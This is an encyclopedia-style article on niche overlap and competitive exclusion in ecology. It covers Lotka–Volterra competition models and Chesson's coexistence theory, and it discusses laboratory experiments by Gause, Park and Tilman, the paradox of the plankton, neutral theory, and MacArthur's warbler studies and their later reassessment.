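# Niche overlap and competitive exclusion: when one competitor displaces another

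## Niches, competition and the conditions for coexistence

In ecology, competitive exclusion is the loss of one species from a place because another keeps their shared resources below the level the first needs. Niche overlap measures how strongly two species limit each other compared with how strongly each limits itself. Ecologists have long linked the two through the rule of thumb that species living in the same way on the same scarce resource cannot coexist for long, while species that differ enough can. The rule is often called Gause's law, after the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, whose laboratory experiments in the 1930s made it famous. It accounts well for some replacements of one species by another, but it is harder to reconcile with forests, reefs and grasslands, where many apparently similar species live side by side. Much of the theory since Gause has concerned how similar species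 can be and still coexist, and which one will be lost when they cannot.

### What a niche is

Joseph Grinnell, an American zoologist, used "niche" in 1917 to mean roughly where a species lives, which most biologists would now call its habitat. The English ecologist Charles Elton used it in 1927 to mean what a species does, that is, what it eats and what eats it. Grinnell's sense covers what the surroundings provide for the species, while Elton's also includes the species' effect on them. Explaining competition requires both, because one bird harms another by eating seeds that the other would have eaten. So a niche is best defined as the conditions and resources a population needs, together with its effect on them.

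Hutchinson's *Concluding Remarks* (1957), the closing address of a symposium, described the niche geometrically. If two variables, such as temperature and salinity, are plotted against each other, the lowest and highest values of each at which a species can survive and reproduce enclose an area. Adding a third variable turns the area into a volume, and including every relevant factor produces a region in a space of many dimensions. Hutchinson called this region the fundamental niche. It contains every combination of conditions in which the species could persist indefinitely without competitors or natural enemies. The realised niche is the part of the fundamental niche that remains available to the species when competitors and enemies are present.

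Hutchinson acknowledged the limits of his definition of the niche. It treats every point inside the boundary as equally good, although most species do badly near their limits. It also describes a single moment, so an owl and a hawk that take the same mice, one by night and one by day, have separate niches. He had little interest in the textbook claim that two species with identical niches cannot coexist, since no two real species are likely to be identical. The principle is therefore open to a complaint he also raised, that with enough work an ecologist will always find some difference between two species that live together, so finding one proves little. Ecologists need to know how much difference is enough for coexistence, and a map of tolerances does not show this. The philosopher Justus (2019) makes a related criticism, that neither Gause's remarks on niches nor Hutchinson's definition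 offers much guidance on how to derive the numbers in a competition model from a niche.

### Competing, and losing

Species compete in two main ways. In exploitation competition, one species harms another by using up a shared resource, as when two kinds of aphid draw sap from the same plant and each leaves less for the other. In interference competition, one species harms another directly, as when an animal chases another off a feeding ground or a plant poisons the soil around it. The distinction matters for predicting the outcome, because a poor forager can still win by fighting.

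Displacement is one population's loss of numbers, range or resources to another, and extinction is its extreme case. A shift to other resources is different from displacement. A population that switches to food its competitor leaves alone may recover its former numbers, making up for the loss, or it may survive in smaller numbers, in which case the competitor has still displaced it.

Hutchinson's example is a pair of small freshwater crustaceans, *Gammarus pulex* and *Gammarus deubeni*, whose distribution in the British Isles the zoologist Hynes had worked out. *G. pulex* is the common species in England and most of mainland Scotland, while *G. deubeni* lives in Ireland, Shetland, Orkney, most of the other Scottish islands and Cornwall. Their fundamental niches probably overlap, and *G. pulex* seems to win within the overlap. But *G. deubeni* tolerates more salt, so it can be displaced from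 fresh water and still survive in brackish water, as it does all round northern Europe. This evidence is indirect because it comes from distribution maps, and Hynes could not explain why *G. deubeni* was also missing from various suitable but unoccupied waters.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The standard model of two competitors comes from the work of Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka in the 1920s and early 1930s. In the form that Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, use, it reads:

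dN1/dt = r1·N1·(1 − a11·N1 − a12·N2)

dN2/dt = r2·N2·(1 − a21·N1 − a22·N2)

N1 and N2 are the numbers of individuals of the two species, and r1 and r2 are the rates at which each species would grow if resources were plentiful. Each of the four competition coefficients is the fraction by which one competitor reduces a species' growth rate. The first digit marks the species affected and the second marks the species causing the effect, so a12 is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, and a11 is the effect of one individual of species 1 on its own species.

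Suppose species 2 has the place to itself. It grows until a22·N2 reaches 1, so it settles at 1/a22 individuals. Now let a few individuals of species 1 arrive, too few to affect anyone. Putting N2 = 1/a22 and N1 = 0 into the first equation gives their growth rate per head:

R1 = r1·(1 − a12/a22)

By the same reasoning, a few individuals of species 2 arriving among a settled population of species 1 grow at the rate R2 = r2·(1 − a21/a11). These are the growth rates when rare, and their signs determine the outcome.

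| Species 1 when rare | Species 2 when rare | Coefficients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| grows | grows | a12 < a22 and a21 < a11 | both persist |
| grows | declines | a12 < a22 and a21 > a11 | species 1 excludes species 2 |
| declines | grows | a12 > a22 and a21 < a11 | species 2 excludes species 1 |
| declines | declines | a12 > a22 and a21 > a11 | the species with the head start excludes the other |

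To coexist, each species must limit itself more than it limits the other (first row). Species 2 stops growing when its members have used up all the room it can use. If each member limits species 1 less than it limits its own species, some room remains for species 1, and a few newcomers can increase. If each member limits species 1 more, species 2 keeps growing past the point at which species 1 begins to shrink. Coexistence requires the first case to hold in both directions, so that whichever species becomes scarce faces less competition and recovers.

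Ecologists call coexistence stable when each competing species tends to recover after becoming scarce. Both populations may fluctuate widely for centuries and still meet this condition.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

The condition contains two different things, and the ecologist Peter Chesson found a way to separate them, which he developed in papers that include *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000). Start from the two ratios that decide the matter. One is a21/a11, the harm an individual of species 1 does to species 2 for each unit of harm it does to its own species. The other is a12/a22, the same ratio for species 2. Multiply them and take the square root, which gives their geometric mean, and the result is niche overlap:

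ρ = √(a12·a21 / (a11·a22))

Divide the first by the second and take the square root, and the result is the fitness ratio:

κ1/κ2 = √(a21·a22 / (a11·a12))

Nothing has gone missing in the change, since the two original ratios come straight back: a21/a11 equals ρ multiplied by κ1/κ2, and a12/a22 equals ρ divided by κ1/κ2. Coexistence requires both to be less than 1. The first requirement puts the fitness ratio below 1/ρ and the second puts it above ρ, so

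ρ < κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ

Fitness here means a species' average competitive ability and has no evolutionary meaning, as Valladares, Bastias and colleagues (2015) point out in *Species coexistence in a changing world*. Chesson's *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* explains how this fitness, κ, is calculated in the ecologist Robert MacArthur's model of animals sharing several foods. It is the difference between the food a species could harvest if nobody had depleted it and the food it needs to hold its numbers steady, divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in food supply. Overlap in this model depends on how similar the species' patterns of consumption are. If one species eats twice as much of every food as the other, overlap is complete, and the difference in appetite is counted in κ.

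As Chesson puts it, a fitter species harms its rival only to the extent that they overlap. At ρ = 2/3, species 1 must be more than 1.5 times as fit as species 2 to exclude it. At ρ = 0 no advantage is large enough. At ρ = 1 any advantage is enough, and if the species share a single resource, the winner is the one that can maintain its population at the lowest level of that resource (R*). If overlap is complete and fitness exactly equal, neither species tends to recover when it becomes scarce, and their numbers drift at random until one disappears. Overlap ρ can also exceed 1, when each species harms the other more than itself, for instance by poisoning it. Then no fitness ratio allows coexistence, and between evenly matched rivals the one with the head start wins, as in the last row of the table.

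Hynes found that the crustacean *G. pulex* has two or three times the reproductive potential of *G. deubeni*. If we treat this as a higher r and assume that the two are otherwise equal and that a competitor reduces either species' growth by the same absolute amount, then doubling r1 halves both a11 and a12, because the coefficients are fractions of r1. Overlap stays the same and the fitness ratio doubles. *G. pulex* would then exclude a rival half as fecund unless their overlap were below one half, which in fresh water it may well not be. In brackish water *G. deubeni* has the advantage. These assumptions are generous, and nobody derived the numbers in this calculation from the animals, but it shows why a fast breeder can take over one stretch of a river and fail in the next.

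### A worked example

We set a11 = a22 = 1, so that either species alone settles at a population of 1 in some convenient unit, and vary only the harm each does to the other.

| a12 | a21 | Overlap ρ | Fitness ratios that allow coexistence | Actual κ1/κ2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 1.67 | 1.50 | both persist |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 to 1.67 | 2.00 | species 2 disappears |
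| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.00 | both persist |
| 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.06 | species 2 disappears |

The first two rows have the same overlap and opposite outcomes. In the first, species 2 grows when rare at a tenth of its full rate (1 − 0.9), which is enough for it to persist. In the second, its growth rate when rare is negative (1 − 1.2), so it dies out. In the third row, overlap is nearly complete, but both species persist because they are perfectly matched. This coexistence is fragile. If the coefficients shift to those in the fourth row, a change that few field studies could detect, species 2 dies out.

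Niche overlap determines how large a fitness difference two species can have and still coexist. An ecologist who knew only that ρ was 0.6 would also need the fitness ratio to predict whether both species would persist and, if not, which would be excluded. High overlap makes exclusion more likely because it leaves less room for fitness differences, and two species picked at random will rarely be as well matched as those in the third row.

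A species can also persist with only a small fraction of the population it would have alone. For the first row, the two equations give an equilibrium in which species 1 has about 0.94 of the population it would have alone and species 2 has about 0.16. The two species coexist by the test of growth when rare, although by any ordinary standard species 1 has displaced species 2 from most of what it had.

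### Two dials that turn together

Song and colleagues show that in MacArthur's model, changing a species' overlap with its rival nearly always changes its fitness too, so becoming more different may not be enough to save a species in trouble. They place the foods along a line, by size for example, and give each species a bell-shaped curve of consumption centred on its favourite. Supply also follows a bell curve, with its peak in the middle. Moving a species' favourite food away from its rival's lowers the overlap, but it also changes the species' fitness, because food is more or less plentiful at the new position.

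Their formulas can be used to test how the breadth of supply affects coexistence. Suppose species 1 sits at the peak of supply, both species have a consumption curve of width 1, and species 2 moves away from the peak. If supply is broad, with a width of 2, moving species 2 by one unit reduces overlap to 0.78 and gives species 1 a fitness advantage of 1.11. This is below the limit of 1.28, so both persist. If supply is narrow, with a width of one half, the same move gives the same overlap but an advantage of 1.49, and species 2 disappears. Moving species 2 twice as far reduces overlap to 0.37 and raises the limit to 2.7. Species 2 still disappears, because supply there is so low that the advantage of species 1 rises to nearly 5.

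The same link makes the effects of extra supply hard to predict. Chesson considers a case in which a food that only species 1 eats becomes more plentiful. Overlap falls, which should help species 2, but κ1 also rises, and this has the larger effect. Species 1 becomes more numerous and eats more of the food the two species share, which harms species 2. Similarly, more of a habitat that suits only one species can harm another species elsewhere if the first spreads out from it.

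This entanglement is one reason ecologists disagree about how much the two quantities explain. Song and colleagues see them as summaries of an outcome caused by who eats what and how much of it there is. Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, consider them useful when applied with judgement, but object that people have cited them to support claims the theory does not make, such as that arbitrarily similar species can stably coexist. How similar competitors can be and still coexist is the question of limiting similarity. The condition is still exact for two species if the four coefficients are correct and constant. Problems arise when the coefficients change or when there are more than two species.

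### What the model leaves out

The coefficients in the equations are constant, but real conditions vary, and some of that variation helps species coexist. When two species favour different habitats and each habitat's resources stay local, the habitats have the same effect as separate foods. Desert annual plants probably coexist partly because different species do well in different years, depending on the weather. A lasting change in conditions can make coexistence harder or easier. Valladares and colleagues describe a drought experiment in central European grassland in which the dominant plants suffered, rarer ones persisted and diversity rose. At the boundary between alpine and subalpine vegetation, warming has lowered the fitness of the alpine species and raised that of the subalpine ones, and diversity has increased, at least for now.

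The model also leaves out enemies, or at best includes them implicitly in its coefficients. A predator that feeds mainly on the stronger competitor raises the amount of food that species needs to replace its dead, which lowers its κ and may let a weaker one survive. Predators can also make coexistence harder. Two species that share no food may share a predator or parasite, so an increase in one species supports more of the enemy, which then kills more of the other. Ecologists call this apparent competition. When Chesson and a colleague extended MacArthur's model to include it, the condition for coexistence kept its form, but ρ now measured overlap in enemies as well as food. Where enemies matter more than food, two species with quite separate diets can still exclude one another, and an ecologist who measured only diets would get the overlap wrong.

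Valladares and colleagues review cases, many in alpine and dry habitats, in which one plant shelters another from cold or drought. A model that includes only the harmful effects of neighbours cannot represent this. Its coefficients also stay fixed, although competitors may change one another over generations. Edwards, Kremer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Evolutionarily stable communities* that the common framework for coexistence still needs to incorporate evolution properly.

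The hardest limitation to overcome is the number of species. With two species, whether each can grow when rare determines whether they coexist. With three or more, it may not. Every species in a group may be able to invade when rare, yet the group may still collapse because one successful invasion drives out a species that others depended on. A group can also persist even though one of its members could not return if lost. Advani, Bunin and Mehta (2017), in *Environmental engineering is an emergent feature of diverse ecosystems*, applied MacArthur's model to larger communities, simulating 30 species on 30 resources with randomly drawn parameters. When the species were less specialised, their diets overlapped more and a smaller fraction of them survived, so greater overlap did lead to more exclusion across the community as a whole. Which species were lost depended on the rest of the community,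 because in communities that large the species deplete resources so heavily that they change the available niches. Barabás and colleagues consider communities with many species or complicated dynamics to be mostly beyond the reach of Chesson's theory. The theory is most reliable for two species in a constant environment, conditions that are rare in nature but fairly easy to create in the laboratory.

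## Paramecium, flour beetles and diatoms: exclusion in the laboratory

Gause turned to laboratory experiments because he thought field observation could not explain why one species displaces another. In nature, a species that loses in one niche may survive in a slightly different one, but a test tube can be limited to a single niche. His early attempts gave contradictory results. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he describes growing *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled swimmer that eats bacteria, with another protozoan, *Stylonychia mytilus*, in an oatmeal infusion. Each *Stylonychia* took up the room of 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a denser infusion with wild bacteria, the advantage reversed and *Paramecium* suppressed *Stylonychia*. Gause decided that he would learn nothing until he controlled the kind and quantity of food and the chemistry of the water.

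### Gause's cultures

Gause fed the animals a measured loop of one bacterium, *Bacillus pyocyaneus*, stirred into a weak salt solution in which the bacteria could not multiply. Each tube held 5 cubic centimetres at 26 °C and began with 20 individuals of one species, or 20 each of two. Every day he stirred the tube, removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and discarded them. He then centrifuged the tube to sink the remaining animals and replaced the old liquid with fresh food. Every second day he also washed the animals to remove their waste. The experiment ran for 25 days.

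Gause's main experiment paired *P. caudatum* with *P. aurelia*. Because a *P. aurelia* cell has about 0.39 times the volume of a *P. caudatum* cell, he compared the species by total volume. Alone, each species multiplied quickly and then levelled off. Together, both grew until about the eighth day, and *P. caudatum* at first did slightly better than it had alone. By the eighth day the two were eating all the food, and from then on *P. aurelia* could increase only as *P. caudatum* declined, which it did. Gause repeated the experiment in a better-balanced solution with fewer bacteria, and reported that in this solution one species always displaced the other completely.

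Gause's measurements show that the winner had only a narrow advantage. On the thinner ration, a tube could support 105 units of volume of *P. aurelia* or 64 of *P. caudatum*, so he calculated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*. He used this ratio and its inverse as the competition coefficients once food ran short. With these coefficients, niche overlap is exactly 1, and the fitness ratio is also 1 because each species alone would use up the whole ration, so neither would displace the other.

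The daily sample broke the tie because *P. aurelia* could grow at a rate of 1.12 a day and *P. caudatum* at only 0.79, so *P. aurelia* refilled more of the gap after each removal. If we treat the sampling as a steady loss of 0.1 a day, *P. aurelia* can hold its numbers when about 9 per cent of the ration is left uneaten (0.1/1.12), while *P. caudatum* needs about 13 per cent (0.1/0.79). Once *P. aurelia* has eaten the supply down to 9 per cent, *P. caudatum* declines. Gause gave much the same explanation, though he used the equations only to identify the loser and left the speed of the displacement to later research.

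Which species won also depended on the bacterium, because its waste products slowed *P. caudatum*. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum* grew faster than *P. aurelia* without those products, but that *P. aurelia* better withstood the waste that accumulates in a crowded culture. They concluded that *P. caudatum* has the advantage where speed in using food matters most, and *P. aurelia* where resistance to waste does. An ecologist who knew only that the two species ate the same food could have predicted that one would exclude the other, but not which one would win.

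Gause also paired *P. aurelia* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, on a mixed diet of bacteria and yeast, and both persisted. In *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), he explains that *P. aurelia* made more use of the bacteria suspended in the upper liquid and *P. bursaria* of the yeast that settled on the bottom, although either could live anywhere in the tube. The mixture returned to the same proportions after a disturbance, but only within limits, which Gause attributed to *P. aurelia*'s sensitivity to waste products. *P. caudatum*, which had lost to *P. aurelia*, also coexisted with *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources* also attributes this to a difference in diet, since *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria.

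### Hardin's principle and the charge of circularity

Gause regarded these results as a test of theory that he credited to Lotka and Volterra, not as a general law. Grinnell had already written in 1904 that one of two species with nearly the same food habits would crowd out the other. English ecologists, David Lack above all, attached Gause's name to the idea in the 1940s. Gause came closest to stating it in his 1936 review, where he wrote that a better-adapted species can completely expel a worse one only if the two share a niche. This makes a shared niche necessary for exclusion, whereas the law named after him treats it as sufficient.

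The modern name comes from *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* by the American biologist Hardin (1960), which states the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". Hardin said he chose these four words because they were all ambiguous and nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits. He meant roughly that if two populations do not interbreed, live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other. He added an axiom that no two things in the real world are exactly equal, so one population will always multiply faster.

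He illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawing from each in proportion to his holdings. Eventually the depositor earning 2.01 per cent has everything. The argument is sound, but it leaves out the time required. The ratio between the accounts grows by about one part in ten thousand a year, so if they start equal, one needs some 140,000 years to become a million times larger than the other, and few environments stay the same for that long.

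Critics objected that the exclusion principle was circular. If an ecologist brings together two species that seem alike and one disappears, the result counts as support for the principle. If both persist, the ecologist concludes that they must differ in some way and searches until a difference turns up. The ecologists Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart had warned of this in 1952. Hardin accepted that the procedure was circular but defended it by comparing it with Newton's first law, under which a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. When a body swerves, physicists conclude that a force is acting, so observation cannot test that law in isolation either. Hardin argued that scientists test whole systems of laws, and that exclusion was part of an ecological system still being built.

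The comparison with Newton's system is fair, but that system includes a separate law that gives the size of the force, so a swerve of the wrong size is evidence against it. Ecologists in 1960 had no comparable way to measure how far two species overlapped before seeing whether they coexisted. Hardin conceded that ecologists who were told two species were about to meet could usually predict only that either one would disappear or the two would prove to be different, which covers every possibility.

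In *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science*, the ecologist Lamont Cole found little justification for the principle as usually formulated and warned that a trite maxim might lead ecologists to neglect important evidence. Savile (1960) reported in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* that related arctic plants with extremely similar requirements frequently grow together, because harsh physical conditions often override competition. If cold or drought keeps plants so sparse that they rarely run short of shared resources, they compete too little for one species to exclude another.

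### Park's flour beetles

From the 1940s the American ecologist Thomas Park ran much longer competition experiments with two flour beetles, *Tribolium confusum* and *Tribolium castaneum*, which spend their whole lives in the flour they eat. Park kept them in small containers of flour and yeast at a constant temperature and humidity. He counted the beetles and replaced the flour at regular intervals, in some cultures for years. When he put both species in one container, one of them eventually died out.

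In Park's first set of results, published in 1948, a single-celled parasite called *Adelina* largely determined the winner. *T. confusum* won 66 of 74 contests in cultures that carried the parasite, while *T. castaneum* won 12 of 18 in cultures free of it. The beetles competed for the same flour in both sets, but the parasite harmed *T. castaneum* more, which reversed the usual outcome. Parasites have also decided contests between species in the wild.

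Park then removed the parasite and varied the climate. His 1954 results, as the percentage of contests that each species won, were:

| Climate | *T. confusum* wins | *T. castaneum* wins |
|---|---|---|
| 34 °C, 70% humidity | 0 | 100 |
| 34 °C, 30% humidity | 90 | 10 |
| 29 °C, 70% humidity | 14 | 86 |
| 29 °C, 30% humidity | 87 | 13 |
| 24 °C, 70% humidity | 71 | 29 |
| 24 °C, 30% humidity | 100 | 0 |

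Warm, moist air favoured *T. castaneum* and dry air favoured *T. confusum*, so a change in climate could reverse the result even when the food and container stayed the same. The winner varied between cultures in four of the six climates, although Park had made the cultures as similar as he could. Hardin thought the beetle results supported his principle, since one species always disappeared, and he took the variation as a sign of how little ecologists understood about such competition, even under careful control.

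Another possible explanation is that the beetles eat the eggs and pupae of both species, so they harm each other directly as well as competing for flour. If this harm pushes niche overlap above 1, the species with the head start wins, and when the two start even, a few early deaths can give either one the lead. Some geneticists proposed instead that small founding groups differed by chance in their genes, and hence in competitive ability. Experiments that Park and two colleagues published in 1976 favoured random births and deaths as the explanation. In either case, outcomes in these climates can only be predicted as probabilities, which is how Park treated them in his 1962 survey of the work in *Science*.

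### Tilman's R* rule

Gause and Park found out who would win by running the contest. In the 1970s and 1980s the American ecologist David Tilman developed a way to predict the winner beforehand, from measurements of each species on its own. Consider a species living on one resource:

dN/dt = N·(a·R − d)

N is the number of individuals, R is the amount of the resource available, a is the rate at which the species turns that resource into growth, and d is its death rate. The population holds steady when a·R equals d, which happens at a resource level of

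R* = d/a

A species increases when the resource level is above its R* and declines when the level is below it. A species that has the resource to itself therefore grows and reduces the resource until the level reaches its R*.

Suppose species 1 has an R* of 2 and species 2 has an R* of 3. If species 2 is settled, it holds the resource at 3. Species 1 needs only 2, so a few newcomers increase and pull the level below 3, and species 2 starts to die out. If species 1 is settled first, it holds the resource at 2, and newcomers of species 2 die out. The species with the lower R* wins from either starting point. It need not grow faster when food is plentiful, because a high value of a helps little if d is also high. The 9 and 13 per cent in Gause's tubes are R* values in this sense, with his daily sampling causing the deaths.

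Tilman tested the idea on two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. Diatoms are single-celled algae with silica shells, so they need silicate as well as the phosphate that all algae use. He first grew each species alone to find the concentration of each nutrient at which it grew at half its maximum rate. Algal growth levels off when nutrients are abundant, so R* takes a different form, K·d/(r − d), where K is the half-growth concentration and r the maximum growth rate. For illustration, the last two columns below use a maximum growth rate of 1 per day and a loss rate of 0.25 per day for both species, which makes each R* a third of K. All figures are in micromoles per litre.

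| Diatom | K, phosphate | K, silicate | R*, phosphate | R*, silicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterionella* | 0.04 | 3.9 | 0.013 | 1.3 |
| *Cyclotella* | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.083 | 0.47 |

*Asterionella* can live on less phosphate and *Cyclotella* on less silicate, so the winner should depend on which nutrient is scarce. A diatom is equally limited by both when the ratio of silicate to phosphate equals the ratio of its two K values, which is about 97 for *Asterionella* and about 6 for *Cyclotella*. Above 97, phosphate limits both species, and *Asterionella* should exclude *Cyclotella*. Below 6, silicate limits both, and *Cyclotella* should win. In between, silicate limits *Asterionella* and phosphate limits *Cyclotella*. Each species then takes up more of its own limiting nutrient, relative to the other nutrient, than its rival does. It therefore limits its own growth more than its rival's, and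 both should persist.

Tilman grew the two diatoms together in dozens of cultures, supplying fresh medium continually and varying the ratio of the nutrients, and published the results in 1977. The outcomes largely matched the prediction, and the relative abundance of the two species along a nutrient gradient in Lake Michigan broadly did too. Either diatom can exclude the other, or the two can coexist, depending on the nutrient supply.

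Temperature also affects which diatom wins, as it did for the beetles. In 1981 Tilman and colleagues grew *Asterionella* with another diatom, *Synedra ulna*, under a shortage of silicate. The species with the lower R* won, which was *Asterionella* in cool water and *Synedra* above about 20 °C. On land, Tilman and David Wedin planted pairs of prairie grasses on poor soil in Minnesota and found that the grass that could reduce soil nitrate to the lowest level displaced its rivals within a few years.

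In 2005 Thomas Miller and colleagues reviewed the tests of the wider theory. They judged that only 26 of the more than 1,300 papers citing it contained well-designed tests. The dominant species changed with the ratio of nutrients, as predicted, in 13 of 16 tests, but most of the other predictions had too few tests to judge. Other ecologists replied in 2007 that the review understated the support for R* itself. Most of the evidence comes from plankton in culture. There is little for trees, large animals and other organisms that live too long for anyone to follow the competition to its end, and field sites where a single resource limits every competitor are hard to find. The rule also assumes that rivals affect each other only through the resource, so it cannot predict the result when one of them eats the other's eggs.

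### The paradox of the plankton

According to the R* argument, if the environment is constant and there are no other complications, no more species can persist than there are limiting resources. Each additional species needs a resource for which it is the best competitor. Lakes and oceans appear to break this limit easily. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how many species of floating algae could live together in well-mixed water when nearly all of them need light, carbon dioxide and the same short list of dissolved nutrients. Enrichment experiments made the puzzle harder to explain, because they showed that natural waters are very poor in nutrients in summer, so competition should be severe. He wrote that, by the exclusion principle, one species should outcompete all the others.

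Hutchinson reasoned that the principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, so if it fails in a lake, one of the assumptions must be false there. The assumption usually doubted was equilibrium. Exclusion takes time, and if the seasons change before the leading species has eliminated the others, a different species may take the lead. He compared the time needed for exclusion with the time over which conditions change. If exclusion is much quicker, one species should win, but if the two times are similar, exclusion may never be complete.

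Change alone does not guarantee coexistence, however. If every species responds to the weather in the same way, the best competitor still wins, only later. To coexist, species must do well at different times, and enough of each must survive its bad periods to benefit from the good ones. Competition itself can also cause fluctuations. In 1999 Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed in a model that algae competing for three or more nutrients can make one another's numbers rise and fall indefinitely, and that under such cycles more species persist than there are nutrients.

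Natural enemies can also prevent exclusion. A virus that attacks one kind of alga spreads best when that alga is common, so the best competitor's death rate rises as it becomes more abundant. Its R* rises too, which leaves more of the resource for weaker competitors. Grazing animals have the same effect if they feed mainly on whatever is most abundant. However, a parasite that attacks the weaker competitor hardest speeds up that competitor's loss.

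Water is also less uniform than it looks. Light comes from above and nutrients often rise from below, so a species that needs little light may hold the deeper layers while another holds the surface. Currents stretch water into patches and filaments that mix slowly, so different species can dominate neighbouring patches for a while. Even light can be more than one resource, because species can absorb different colours. In 2004 Maayke Stomp and colleagues grew a red and a green cyanobacterium (a photosynthetic bacterium) together. The green one displaced the red under red light, the red one displaced the green under green light, and the two coexisted under white light.

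Interference within a species can have the same effect as enemies. If consumers of the same species get in one another's way, each one's intake falls as their numbers rise, so a species whose R* is 2 when it is rare might need a resource level of 3.5 once it is common. A rival with a constant R* of 3 could not have invaded under the simple rule, but now it can, because the crowded species no longer draws the resource down below 3. This requires individuals to interfere more with their own species than with rivals, whereas interference mainly with rivals makes exclusion more likely.

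Plankton ecologists have several workable explanations for the paradox, but it is hard to establish how much each one contributes in a particular lake. The R* rule has worked well in the constant flasks it was designed for. The paradox does not refute it, but shows that the number of shared resources is a poor guide to how many species will coexist in a variable, patchy environment.

### Neutral theory

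Another explanation for coexistence does not depend on differences between species. In 2001 the American ecologist Stephen Hubbell, who had spent years mapping the trees of a tropical forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, proposed a theory in which every tree, whatever its species, has the same chance of dying, leaving offspring and sending seeds elsewhere. When a tree dies, the offspring of another tree, chosen at random, takes its place. Rarity gives a species no advantage, so in a closed forest the numbers of each species change at random until only one species remains. In the theory, diversity lasts because seeds arrive from outside and new species occasionally form.

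The mathematics is the same as for random genetic drift. In a closed forest of J trees, a species with n of them has an n/J chance of eventually taking over, and otherwise it disappears. If two species begin with half the trees each, one is lost after an average of about 0.69·J lifetimes. For 10,000 trees that is 6,900 lifetimes, or nearly 350,000 years if a tree lives for 50. One of two equal competitors does eventually exclude the other, but so slowly that a botanist could easily mistake their joint presence for stable coexistence.

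Under Hardin's axiom of inequality, no two species are ever exactly equal. Neutral theory requires them only to be nearly equal, but the margin is small. If one of the two species were 1 per cent more likely to fill each gap, it would reduce the other from half the forest to a few trees in about 900 lifetimes, far sooner than drift would. In a forest of this size, the advantage must be around a hundredth of 1 per cent or less for chance to govern the outcome. Smaller populations drift faster, so chance can govern the outcome even when the advantage is larger.

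Hubbell's neutral model closely reproduced the pattern of a few common and many rare species on Barro Colorado, which surprised ecologists who had assumed that such patterns required niches. But models with niche differences produce very similar curves, so evidence on whether species limit their own numbers is more useful for telling the models apart. In 2000, Kyle Harms and colleagues reported that for all 53 species they examined in the same forest, a smaller proportion of seeds became seedlings where the seeds fell more densely. This puts a tree species at a disadvantage when it becomes common, an effect that neutral theory does not include.

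## Warblers, finches and lizards: species that divide resources

Robert MacArthur, whose model of animals sharing several foods underlies Chesson's measure of fitness, began by studying birds. As a graduate student at Yale in 1956 and 1957, he observed five species of warbler that breed together in the spruce woods of Maine and Vermont: the Cape May, myrtle (now usually called yellow-rumped), black-throated green, Blackburnian and bay-breasted warblers. All five are small and closely related, and they eat mainly insects in summer. Some ornithologists believed that they shared one niche. If they did, four of them should have disappeared under Gause's law.

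### MacArthur's warblers

MacArthur recorded where in a tree each bird fed. According to Stanford's *MacArthur's Warblers*, he measured down from the treetop and out from the trunk, which gave him 16 positions. For example, "T3" meant the new needles and buds at the tip of a branch 20 to 30 feet below the top, and "B2" meant the bare, lichen-covered base of a branch one band higher. The Ecological Society of America (2016) quotes his complaint that hours of watching yielded only seconds of useful observation.

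The species spent their time in different parts of the trees. Cape May warblers kept mostly to the outer branches near the top, black-throated green warblers to the dense branches halfway up, and bay-breasted warblers to the middle interior. Yellow-rumped warblers moved about more than the rest. The species also hunted differently. The Cape May often chased flying insects, the black-throated green hovered, and the bay-breasted searched slowly and probably found more hidden caterpillars. MacArthur concluded that these habits exposed the birds to different foods, so that each species ran short of different food and limited its own numbers more than those of the others. He described this as dividing up, or partitioning, the community's resources.

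Sherry and Kent (2022), in *Extensions and limitations of MacArthur (1958)*, point out that MacArthur never claimed the five diets were separate, although the drawing of a tree that most textbooks reproduce can give that impression. He knew that the birds ate some of the same insects. He also assumed that they must differ somehow. He restated Gause's principle as the claim that a different factor limits each species, and wrote that "there can be no exceptions to it". His study shows how the warblers differ, but this assumption leaves it open to the same charge of circularity as Hardin's principle.

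MacArthur also could not check the diets properly, because insect fragments in a bird's stomach are hard to identify. Miller, Wood and colleagues (2025) instead used insect DNA from droppings that they collected over five summers. Their study, *Reassessing niche partitioning in MacArthur's warblers*, combined this DNA with 20 years of feeding observations of 13 warbler species in one forest in northern New York. The species fed in very different places, as MacArthur had found, but their diets, which included 2,237 kinds of invertebrate, differed little. Close relatives ate similar prey wherever they fed. According to Penn State's *Foraging on the wing* (2025), more than three quarters of the samples contained the same snipe fly, and more than half contained the same weevil. These figures count samples with any trace of the insect, so they do not measure how much of it each bird ate.

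Species with similar diets can have low niche overlap if they feed in different places and the prey in each place stays there, because they then draw on separate food supplies. That may be true of caterpillars at the branch tips and near the trunk, but much less so of snipe flies, which can move between parts of the tree.

Sherry and Kent found similarly high overlap among warblers wintering in Jamaica, and they think competition there is real but spread over many species. All the warblers eat the small insects that are easiest to catch, and so deplete them. When food runs short, a bird that can also find food that is harder to get has an advantage, so the American redstart chases flying insects and the worm-eating warbler picks through hanging dead leaves. Sherry and Kent acknowledge that they cannot yet demonstrate every condition for competition between species. The obvious test is to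 remove one warbler species and see whether the others increase, but with so many competitors the effect on each would be small.

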